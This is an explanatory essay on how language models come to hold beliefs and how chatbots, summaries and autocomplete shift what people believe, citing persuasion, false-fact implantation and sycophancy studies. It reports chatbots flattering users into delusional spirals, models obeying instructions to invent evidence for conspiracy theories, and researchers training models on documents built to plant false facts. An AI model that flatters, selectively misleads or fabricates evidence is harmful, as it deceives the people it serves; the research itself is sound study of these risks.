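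In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked several more recent models 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion, and found that they still leaned progressive overall. GPT-5 gave the conservative answer about 22% of the time. That figure depends on which questions the researchers picked and on GPT-5 having to choose one of two sides, so it is better evidence that a slant exists than of its size.

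### Rules that companies write down

Some of the shaping is deliberate and public. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. According to Willison (2026, *Claude's new constitution*), the document is more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

A document like this can affect a model only if it becomes part of the model's training or instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training material. Claude writes texts that help a model learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, and answers that follow it. Claude also ranks possible answers, as human raters do in the example with Anna. Anthropic can then train later versions on all of this.

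A model can reproduce text it was trained on. Before Anthropic had published the document, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its own values that wasn't in its system prompt. Willison reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the document in training.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. It covers, among other things, whose instructions a model should follow when OpenAI, developers and users disagree, and how it should behave when none of them has given instructions. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read, while OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as mainly for humans. OpenAI still uses the Spec in training, where it rewards models partly for answers that follow it.

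Far fewer people write these rules than write the text used in pretraining. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, and dozens of people have contributed text. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and the proposed rules, though the company admits that these don't yet reflect a broad range of views. Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, which gave those models some influence over the rules for their successors.

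Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o. OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps: the Spec usually describes behaviour that the company hopes to reach within about three months, training can accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, and no training can cover every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

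### Planting a claim on purpose

Rules mostly concern values and conduct, but someone may want a model to believe one particular thing. The experiments with false facts, such as the 450°F cake, are the best measurements of how well training can instill such a belief. Slocum and colleagues staged debates in which a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The trained models mostly kept defending the false facts, often citing details from the invented documents.

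Longer reasoning hardly helped either. In one case, a model's reasoning covered both temperatures and identified 350°F as the common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. A simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could usually separate the planted falsehoods from true statements, but it failed for the most plausible ones, including every planted claim about events after the model's training data ended.

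The durability seems to come from changing the weights, since models gave up claims more easily when the claims were only in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise, which is to train a model on a few hundred documents per fact, each preceded by a prompt stating the fact, so that the model will take such prompts more seriously. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the belief still gave way under repeated challenges more easily than one trained directly into the weights.

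People outside the company can't change the model's weights, but they can publish text and hope that developers collect it. State media publish on an enormous scale, whether or not they intend to influence chatbots, and Waight and colleagues worry that governments now have more reason to try. Slocum and colleagues' results don't transfer directly to this case. Their invented documents made up half of the material in the further training, while a campaigner's pages would be a tiny part of the web, and developers might filter them out. Publishing works faster when a chatbot searches the web before answering, because it can then use a page without any retraining. But a model is also easier to talk out of a claim it has only just read than one it learned in training.

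### What one conversation can change

People who can't train a chatbot can still argue with it. Geng and colleagues tested how much arguing can change a model's position, using other models in place of people. They asked a model for its position on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer a risky request, had it debate another model, and then asked again.

After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. This rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position much less often, in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases. For the risky requests, the researchers chose cases where the two models initially disagreed, so these numbers probably overstate how often an ordinary conversation would change a model's position.

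Models also changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. Geng and colleagues gave them long political texts to read, up to 80,000 words, and then repeated the 51 survey questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, generally towards the politics of the text. When GPT-5 did its own web research instead, it changed only 1.7%, perhaps because the research software kept short excerpts and summaries, while the reading task supplied whole books.

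The researchers then blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question, expecting the shift to shrink, but it didn't consistently. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than particular facts in it. If that is right, the models were picking up an outlook, much as Anna did from her parents. But this test covered only two models and six texts, and the researchers say they don't know the underlying mechanism.

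It is also unclear how many of these shifts are changes of belief in the sense used here, which requires a model to rely on a claim as well as assert it. When Geng and colleagues gave GPT-5 tasks in which each action implied a position, persuasion changed its actions in 43.3% of cases, compared with 72.7% for its statements. They measured both immediately afterwards, so the results don't show how long the shifts last.

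A chatbot with a memory saves notes about the user and adds them to later conversations, so what a user says in one conversation can influence the next. One remark from Anna about Chernobyl could affect answers months later, even though the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it generally does.

### Can a model get outside its training?

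Part of what AI models now learn is not just a mixture of people's opinions. It is still literally true that a machine cannot step outside its training, but only in the trivial sense that anything that changes a model's weights counts as training.

Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes a program, another program runs it, and the model gets a reward if the result is correct. A proof checker can do the same for mathematics. Even if every programmer on the web recommended a method that didn't work, a model trained this way could learn to avoid it, because programs that used it would fail the test. According to Shapira and colleagues, if a reward for checkable tasks favours wrong answers, somebody has set up the check badly, whereas a reward learned from people can favour wrong answers because those people did.

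People still choose the tasks and write the programs that check the answers, so this only partly removes human influence. It also helps least with questions like Anna's, because a program can check whether someone has divided the number of deaths by the amount of electricity correctly, but not whether a small risk of a terrible accident is worth taking. OpenAI gives a similar reason for needing a Model Spec. It says intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but doesn't settle which values should take priority when they conflict.

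A model might still learn careful habits from checkable tasks and apply them to everything else, but the evidence from planted facts is discouraging. The model that settled on 450°F had been trained to reason at length, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that this training gives models little incentive to question what they already firmly believe. But they tested this on only one fairly small model and six planted facts, so stronger models could well do better.

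### Why "continuous" is the wrong word

The word "continuously" in Pedreschi and colleagues' definition of coevolution describes chatbot users better than it describes the chatbots. A user may change a little each time she reads an answer, but her replies don't change the model's weights, however good her arguments are. Her feedback can change the weights only if the company later uses it for training, where it is mixed with feedback from a great many other people.

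OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or roughly one every two or three months. Between updates, the company could still change the system prompt within hours, as it did one Sunday night, but such a change was the company's decision, not something the model had learned from users. In the feedback loop between users and the model, the model therefore changes in steps, at times the developer chooses.

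A chatbot with memory can update its notes about a user after every conversation, so the two can influence each other daily even though the shared model stays the same.

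## How AI systems change what people believe

Anna could pick up a belief about nuclear power from an AI system in at least four ways. She could argue with a chatbot about it. She could ask for a summary of what happened at Chernobyl, without wanting anyone's opinion. She could write to her member of parliament while her email program suggests how to finish each sentence. Or she could start using words a chatbot uses often, as people did with "delve".

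She would notice some of these influences more than others. In an argument, she knows that the chatbot disagrees with her and that she may change her mind. When she reads a summary or sees a suggestion, she probably knows that an AI system wrote it, but she may not notice that it leans one way or that her own opinion has moved. She may not connect a new word with AI at all. Open argument is the easiest of the four to notice, and so to argue back against, but it has produced some of the largest shifts in the experiments so far.

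### Arguing with a chatbot before an election

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts reached about 10 points.

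Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on such a scale still prefers the other candidate, so these shifts don't mean that 4% or 10% of people switched sides. The American shift may have been smaller because voters there had already heard so much about Trump, which would fit Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why late campaign contact has so little effect.

According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the shifts were well above those typical of political advertising, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. However, ordinary campaign contact also often had an effect at first, so Kalla and Broockman's average of zero isn't the right comparison for the immediate shifts.

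The main weakness is that participants had agreed to take part in a study and knew, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, that the chatbot would try to persuade them. A campaign that wanted to use such a chatbot on Trump voters would first have to get them to talk to it.

In a larger project on what makes a chatbot persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people. The most persuasive chatbots were the ones that gave the most information, not the best storytellers or the best at adapting to each person, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. They also gave the most misinformation. David Rand, who worked on both this project and the election experiments, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling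 than the truth. A likelier explanation is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a fair comparison between chatbots and human persuaders. People from a paid survey website rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. Half the conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

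The models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, which was more than any group of humans managed.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement over control | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
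| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching used a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the model would have written in their place at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the models' average.

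The gap did close when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the models did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of humans and models, the average number of claims predicted about 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

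That last figure comes from only 13 groups, and slowing the model down also made people enjoy the conversations less and feel less understood. But both results suggest that the models won by saying more in the same time, not by using some special trick. If so, text puts human debaters at a particular disadvantage. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds produces 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. The software also stopped debaters from pasting in prepared arguments and from typing while the other person wrote. A world champion in the same room as the listener might do much better, though we can't tell from this study.

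In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked people about the same proposals again, and about two-thirds answered. Among them, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The human effect faded much as Kalla and Broockman found campaign effects do. The models' remaining 1.9 points are harder to dismiss, because people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have little reason to still do so months later. Still, about 85% of the models' effect was gone, whereas the Chinese textbooks had measurable effects up to nearly four years after students left school.

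In the same study, 48% of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. The 48% isn't directly comparable to the median persuasion rate of 8% for the textbooks, and it overstates the effect of the conversation, because it includes people who would have changed their answer without hearing any argument. It also describes opinions only a few minutes after the conversation.

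### When the chatbot argues for something false

If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, a chatbot could be as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, and was allowed to lie in most of the experiments.

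In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o changed belief by about as much in each direction as the version without safeguards, so its safeguards made little difference. One participant was 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aeroplanes to control people's behaviour. This confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the model corrected the false claims.

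The averages don't show that, in the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. So the model led many people to think there might be something to a conspiracy theory, and persuaded a smaller number to more or less abandon one.

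The researchers then instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued against the theories, it was about as persuasive as before, lowering belief by 11 points. When told to argue for them, it raised belief by only about 4.6 points, partly because it failed to do so in about 15% of these conversations. Often it started with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these cases belief fell by 14 points. But even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before.

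The instruction didn't remove the effect because true statements can also mislead. A model can truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments on the public and leave out the evidence against the conspiracy theory it is arguing for. Even without the instruction, most of the model's claims for conspiracy theories were accurate. The most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. An instruction to be truthful may also fail to make a model accurate. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that those chatbots spread inaccuracies unevenly despite explicit instructions to stay truthful.

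In the last experiment, four newer models were told to convince people of the theories and allowed to invent evidence, and the results differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Companies can evidently build models that resist such instructions.

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false claims right after measuring belief. In the first experiment, this lowered belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. That result is reassuring, but because the corrections came so soon, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without them. The participants had also picked theories they were unsure about, and firm believers or sceptics might have changed their views less.

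These results make it somewhat harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. People could in principle have checked every claim the models made, but 37 claims in about 14 minutes, more than two a minute, left little time to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). They also found that people felt they had learned a lot from false claims as often as from true ones. A persuader can therefore be completely open about its purpose while its audience has hardly any chance of telling which of its claims are true.

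### A summary that nobody meant to slant

Most people who ask a chatbot for facts aren't looking for an argument. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent bias in the text can still influence readers' opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the founding of ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read GPT-4o's, which were also factually accurate. Everyone then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

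On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and GPT-4o's readers 3.57, a difference of 14% of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 56% of GPT-4o's readers were more liberal than the typical Wikipedia reader, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers describe this as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one. This slightly overstates the change, since the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5.

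That is about as large as the effects of the Chinese textbooks, so reading two short summaries seems to have changed beliefs about as much as studying a school subject. But the readers answered immediately, while some of the students answered years after leaving school. If the effects of summaries fade as quickly as those of conversations, very little of the 0.1 points would remain by the following year.

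The effect of the default summaries is also fragile. When the researchers looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, it was not statistically significant in any of the three groups, and a further test moderately favoured no effect. When they told GPT-4o to frame the events in a liberal way, the effect was about twice as large and appeared in all three groups. A conservative framing moved readers 0.11 points in a conservative direction, but the effect was clear only among those who were already conservative.

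Wikipedia may not be a neutral baseline, so a slant in its summaries could explain some of the gap. Other models could also lean differently. But GPT-4o tended to write liberal summaries of a wide range of similar events, which makes it less likely that these two were due to chance. It is therefore reasonable to believe that a latent bias can influence readers, but the size of its effect is much less certain than that of open argument.

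### Suggestions that finish a sentence

A summary is a separate text that Anna could compare with another one, but an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of her own sentence. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People who had a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without one. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the assistant's opinion.

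What people write with an AI assistant would prove little about their beliefs on its own, because they may accept a suggestion to save time. The opinions they give afterwards are better evidence. In a larger follow-up study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write about questions such as whether schools should use standardised tests and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Scientific American reports that the researchers deliberately biased the assistant's suggestions. For example, someone writing about the death penalty might see suggestions that opposed it.

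According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by almost half a point on a five-point scale. That is more than four times the shift from GPT-4o's summaries, though the summaries, unlike the assistant's suggestions, were not deliberately slanted, and the questions were different. About three-quarters of the participants thought the suggestions were balanced. They knew they were using an AI assistant but did not notice its slant.

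Weeks before the second experiment, its 1,097 participants gave their opinions. Those who then wrote without an assistant barely changed their opinions, so the shift among those who used one wasn't just the result of thinking about the subject. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes two further results that help explain the shift.

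Attitudes also shifted among people who never accepted a suggestion from the assistant. So the effect can't depend entirely on people putting the assistant's words into their own text and then adjusting their opinions to match. Seeing the suggestions may be enough. Because people chose whether to accept suggestions, those who accepted none may differ from the rest, but one would expect them to be harder to influence.

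The researchers also gave some people similar points as a fixed list to read. The list changed their attitudes less than the suggestions did, so the information alone doesn't fully explain the effect. Suggestions may have more influence because they arrive just as a person is deciding what to think, or because people skim a list but can't help reading words that appear next to their cursor. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

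The researchers surveyed attitudes after the writing task, so the published results also provide little evidence of how long the shift lasts. The experiments used deliberately biased assistants, so they show what a company or government could do with autocomplete if it wanted to, but they don't measure how much the ordinary autocomplete in Anna's email program changes her views today.

### Why some warnings work better than others

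Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that explaining an AI writing assistant's bias to people, before or after the writing task, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because such warnings and explanations can protect people against ordinary misinformation.

In conversations, however, a warning did help people resist persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing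 party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. Among people who had agreed strongly with the mistaken view, 34% gave it up completely without the warning and 22% did so with it.

The contrast may come from what the warnings said, since hearing that a tool favors the other party is a stronger reason for distrust than hearing only that it is slanted. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results partly support this. Their partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a message to another group, which said that AI models have biases that companies try to correct but didn't name a party.

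But the setting may matter as well. When DiGiuseppe and Robison compared the transcripts, they found that people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. In a conversation people can argue back, but someone who has been warned about autocomplete is writing a letter and has nobody to contradict. The two studies differ in the warning, the channel and the subject, so neither explanation is proven.

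Even the strongest warning left nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's effect intact. It also made people hold on to beliefs that the chatbot, which was instructed to argue truthfully, was trying to correct. Warning people about a source can make them more resistant to persuasion without making them better at telling true claims from false ones.

### When only the words change

The researchers who traced "delve" through podcasts and YouTube talks have since extended their analysis to more than a million hours of speech. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment and finds that people began to use ChatGPT's favoured words more often in spontaneous speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen et al., 2024) examines more than 30,000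 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common in both the papers' abstracts and the talks.

People may pick up words from language models without knowing where they got them, which makes this kind of influence especially hard to notice. Yakura and colleagues conclude that people internalise the models' word choices. That seems plausible for spontaneous speech. Prepared talks have a simpler explanation, because a speaker who drafts a talk with ChatGPT will read out its words whether or not she has started using them herself.

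Neither explanation involves a change of belief. Someone who thinks reactors are safe can say either "delve into the risks of nuclear power" or "look into the risks of nuclear power". A researcher who starts calling a result "significant" instead of "important" may think just as highly of it as before. Counting words therefore doesn't show that a belief has changed. To show that, someone has to find out what the person would now assert and what she relies on when she votes or spends money.

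Some words imply a claim. Whether Anna calls Chernobyl an "accident" or a "crime" suggests whom she blames, and if a model taught a whole country to prefer one of these words, people's opinions there might change too. The results on summaries make this more believable, since those texts influenced readers through framing while keeping to the facts. But "delve" and "significant" don't imply claims like this. Their spread shows that words can pass from a language model into many people's everyday speech within a few years, but not that opinions spread the same way.

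### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all of these experiments expose people to an AI system once, or a few times on different subjects. Someone who uses a chatbot daily for years is in a different position, and it isn't obvious how to get from one to the other. Suppose each conversation moves a person by 4 points, and a third of any shift is left after a month. With one conversation a month, the shift right after each conversation climbs towards

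4 / (1 − 1/3) = 6 points

and stops there. With one conversation a week and the same rate of fading, it climbs to about 18 points. Both figures assume that the tenth conversation on a subject persuades as well as the first, which seems unlikely, because people will have heard most of the arguments by then. They also assume steady fading. If two-thirds of an effect really disappeared every month, practically nothing would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about a seventh of theirs. They call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the history summaries, similarly describes the effects as modest but possibly compounding with frequent use, which that study didn't test. Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social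 judgements*, did have people respond to an AI system hundreds of times, but on quick judgements such as whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy.

The experiments also mostly measured answers to survey questions rather than what people do. The best exception is a fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect. The gifts were real money, but giving a few pence is a much smaller commitment than voting or donating every month.

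There are also signs that changes in belief don't always lead to matching changes in behaviour. The same researchers cite their earlier work, in which a conversation's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on actions such as signing petitions, and conversations full of information did less to move people to political action. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants also wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of participants who would publicly support it by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points, depending on the model. For most of the models, private belief had moved about as far in both cases, so measuring it alone would have overestimated how far the theories would spread. People may be more careful about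 what they post than what they tell a researcher, since sharing something false can damage their reputation.

Finally, the researchers decided who would talk to which system and mostly about what. This makes the experiments convincing, because it rules out the problem with comparing Fox News viewers to everyone else, but in ordinary use people make these choices themselves. Anna asked about nuclear power because she was already wondering whether she was right. Other people may pick a chatbot whose politics they like, stop using one that annoys them, and never ask about the subjects on which it might have changed their minds. Heavy users may also respond differently from the average participant. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while people who used it more often were harder to move. Heavy users who trust a chatbot could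 be more or less open to its influence than average, depending on which tendency is stronger.

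## What happens when one person and one AI system influence each other repeatedly

In nearly all the persuasion experiments, influence ran one way, because the researchers decided in advance what the chatbot would argue for. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot let a bias pass from people to an AI system and then to other people, and measured it at each stage. Their paper, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, reports several experiments with 1,401 people in total.

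### A slight mistake about sad faces

Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" for 53.08% of all sets. That share fell with practice, from 56.72% in the first of four blocks to 51.87% in the rest.

Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. The model classified about 65% of 300 new sets as "more sad", when only half of them were. Its bias was therefore about 15 percentage points, compared with 3 in the answers it was trained on.

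The model amplified the slant in people's answers because those answers were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, and when the faces don't reliably predict someone's answer, a model's best guess is the more common answer. When the model was trained on correct answers with 3% of them switched to "more sad", it had a slant of only 3 points, but when it was trained on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it output "more sad" every time. Preference training can amplify a modest majority among raters in a similar way.

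A new group of 50 people then did the task with the model. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the model's answer differed. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer for that set, also shifted. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone, but 61.44% of the time by the last of six blocks with the model, so they had learned the model's bias as well as deferring to its answers.

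For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with 50 people, who studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. These 50 chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Other participants then worked with their answers. In two further versions, the researchers told participants the wrong source for the answers.

| Whose answers participants saw | What the researchers told them | Share of first answers that were "more sad" |
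|---|---|---|
| The model's | An AI | Rose from 50.72% to 61.44% |
| The model's | Another person | Rose from 50.5% to 55.28% |
| People's | An AI | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People's | Another person | Averaged 51.45%, with no significant rise |

Both the answers and the label influenced participants, and the label had an especially large effect on whether they changed their answers. They did so in 11% of disagreements when they knew the other answer came from a person, and in 32% when the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's. Some of the model's influence therefore came from what participants already thought about AI.

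The same process can make people more accurate. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and worked with several algorithms in turn. One always gave the correct figure, and it reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.03 to 13.48 points. Another guessed about 25 points too high on average, and it shifted people's own estimates from 0.62 to 2.66 points too high. Relative to people's starting points, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. They may have noticed that the biased algorithm was often wrong and assumed they were ignoring it.

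A third experiment tested something closer to a belief about society than judging dots. It used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results were white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.36% of cases before seeing some of these images for 1.5 seconds each, and in 38.20% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

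Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but they tested a three-step chain. Each stage used new people, and they never retrained the model on the answers of people it had influenced. Another round might have increased the slant, since the third group's answers leaned further towards "more sad" than the first group's. But people who worked alone tended to lose the slant with practice, which would counteract an increase. They also didn't test whether the effect lasted after the experiment.

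### A chatbot that agrees too readily

A user and a chatbot can influence each other within a single conversation, without any retraining. The chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just said, and the user's next message depends on that reply.

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) calls this "delusional spiraling", in which long conversations leave someone dangerously confident in an outlandish belief. It cites the Human Line Project, which has documented almost 300 cases. Such a count can't show how many of these people would have become deluded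 without a chatbot.

The usual suspect is sycophancy, which training can produce because people reward agreement. Chandra and colleagues asked whether it could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence she gets. In each round of their model:

1. The user states an opinion. The more confident she is in a belief, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot looks up some relevant facts.
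3. It picks one to tell her.
4. She updates her confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Suppose Anna is 50% confident that a nearby reactor is unsafe, when it is actually safe. The chatbot finds two facts per round. In the paper's simulations, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. A fact that suggests danger multiplies Anna's odds by (3/5) / (2/5), or 1.5, so three in a row take her from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%. A fact that suggests safety undoes one step.

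An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random, so it misleads Anna 40% of the time and she will probably learn the truth. Now suppose the chatbot never lies but always picks a fact that supports what she has just said, if it has one. When she says the reactor is unsafe, she hears a misleading fact unless both facts point to safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. So she hears one 64% of the time. When she says it is safe, she hears a misleading fact only if both are misleading, or 16% of the time. If p is her confidence that the reactor is unsafe, then

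chance that the next fact misleads her = 0.64 × p + 0.16 × (1 − p)

At 50% confidence this is 40%, the same as with the impartial chatbot, but it passes 50% once she is more than about 71% confident. Three misleading facts in a row are enough to get her there, and above that level each reply is more likely to push her further from the truth than back towards it. If the conversation can go on indefinitely, then on these numbers about 15% of people who start like Anna would at some point reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, even though the chatbot tells them nothing false. With the impartial chatbot, less than 1% would.

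Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Even a chatbot that flattered the user in one reply out of ten produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one. When the chatbot flattered in every reply and could also invent facts, half of the simulated users ended up convinced of the falsehood. A chatbot that invented claims at random, whatever the user had said, caused fewer spirals than one that invented flattering claims just as often. Within the model, this is good evidence that the feedback loop between user and chatbot causes some of the spirals.

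The Anna in this example reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot picks its facts at random. So the researchers also simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates how much from its replies. She spiralled much less often, but when between 10 and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became so obvious that she stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that flattered only with true facts misled this user more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

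The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other chatbots to consult. She also starts out 50% confident in the falsehood, while few people are anywhere near that confident that they live in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues report that lower initial confidence makes spirals rarer but doesn't change the pattern. Their model is a convincing argument that sensible people can end up with foolish beliefs. But we can't use it to determine how common spirals are, or whether the people in the documented cases were reasoning well.

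### Whose belief is it?

*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) argues that a chatbot can be part of how a person thinks, rather than only a source of facts, as it is in this model. The paper builds on a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what brain cells do for other people.

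Osler imagines Otto using a chatbot that stores his earlier conversations. He asks it for his favourite places in New York, and its list includes a museum that doesn't exist. On her view, Otto's own remembering has gone wrong, as well as the chatbot's answer, because he does his remembering partly with the chatbot. She calls this hallucinating "with" AI.

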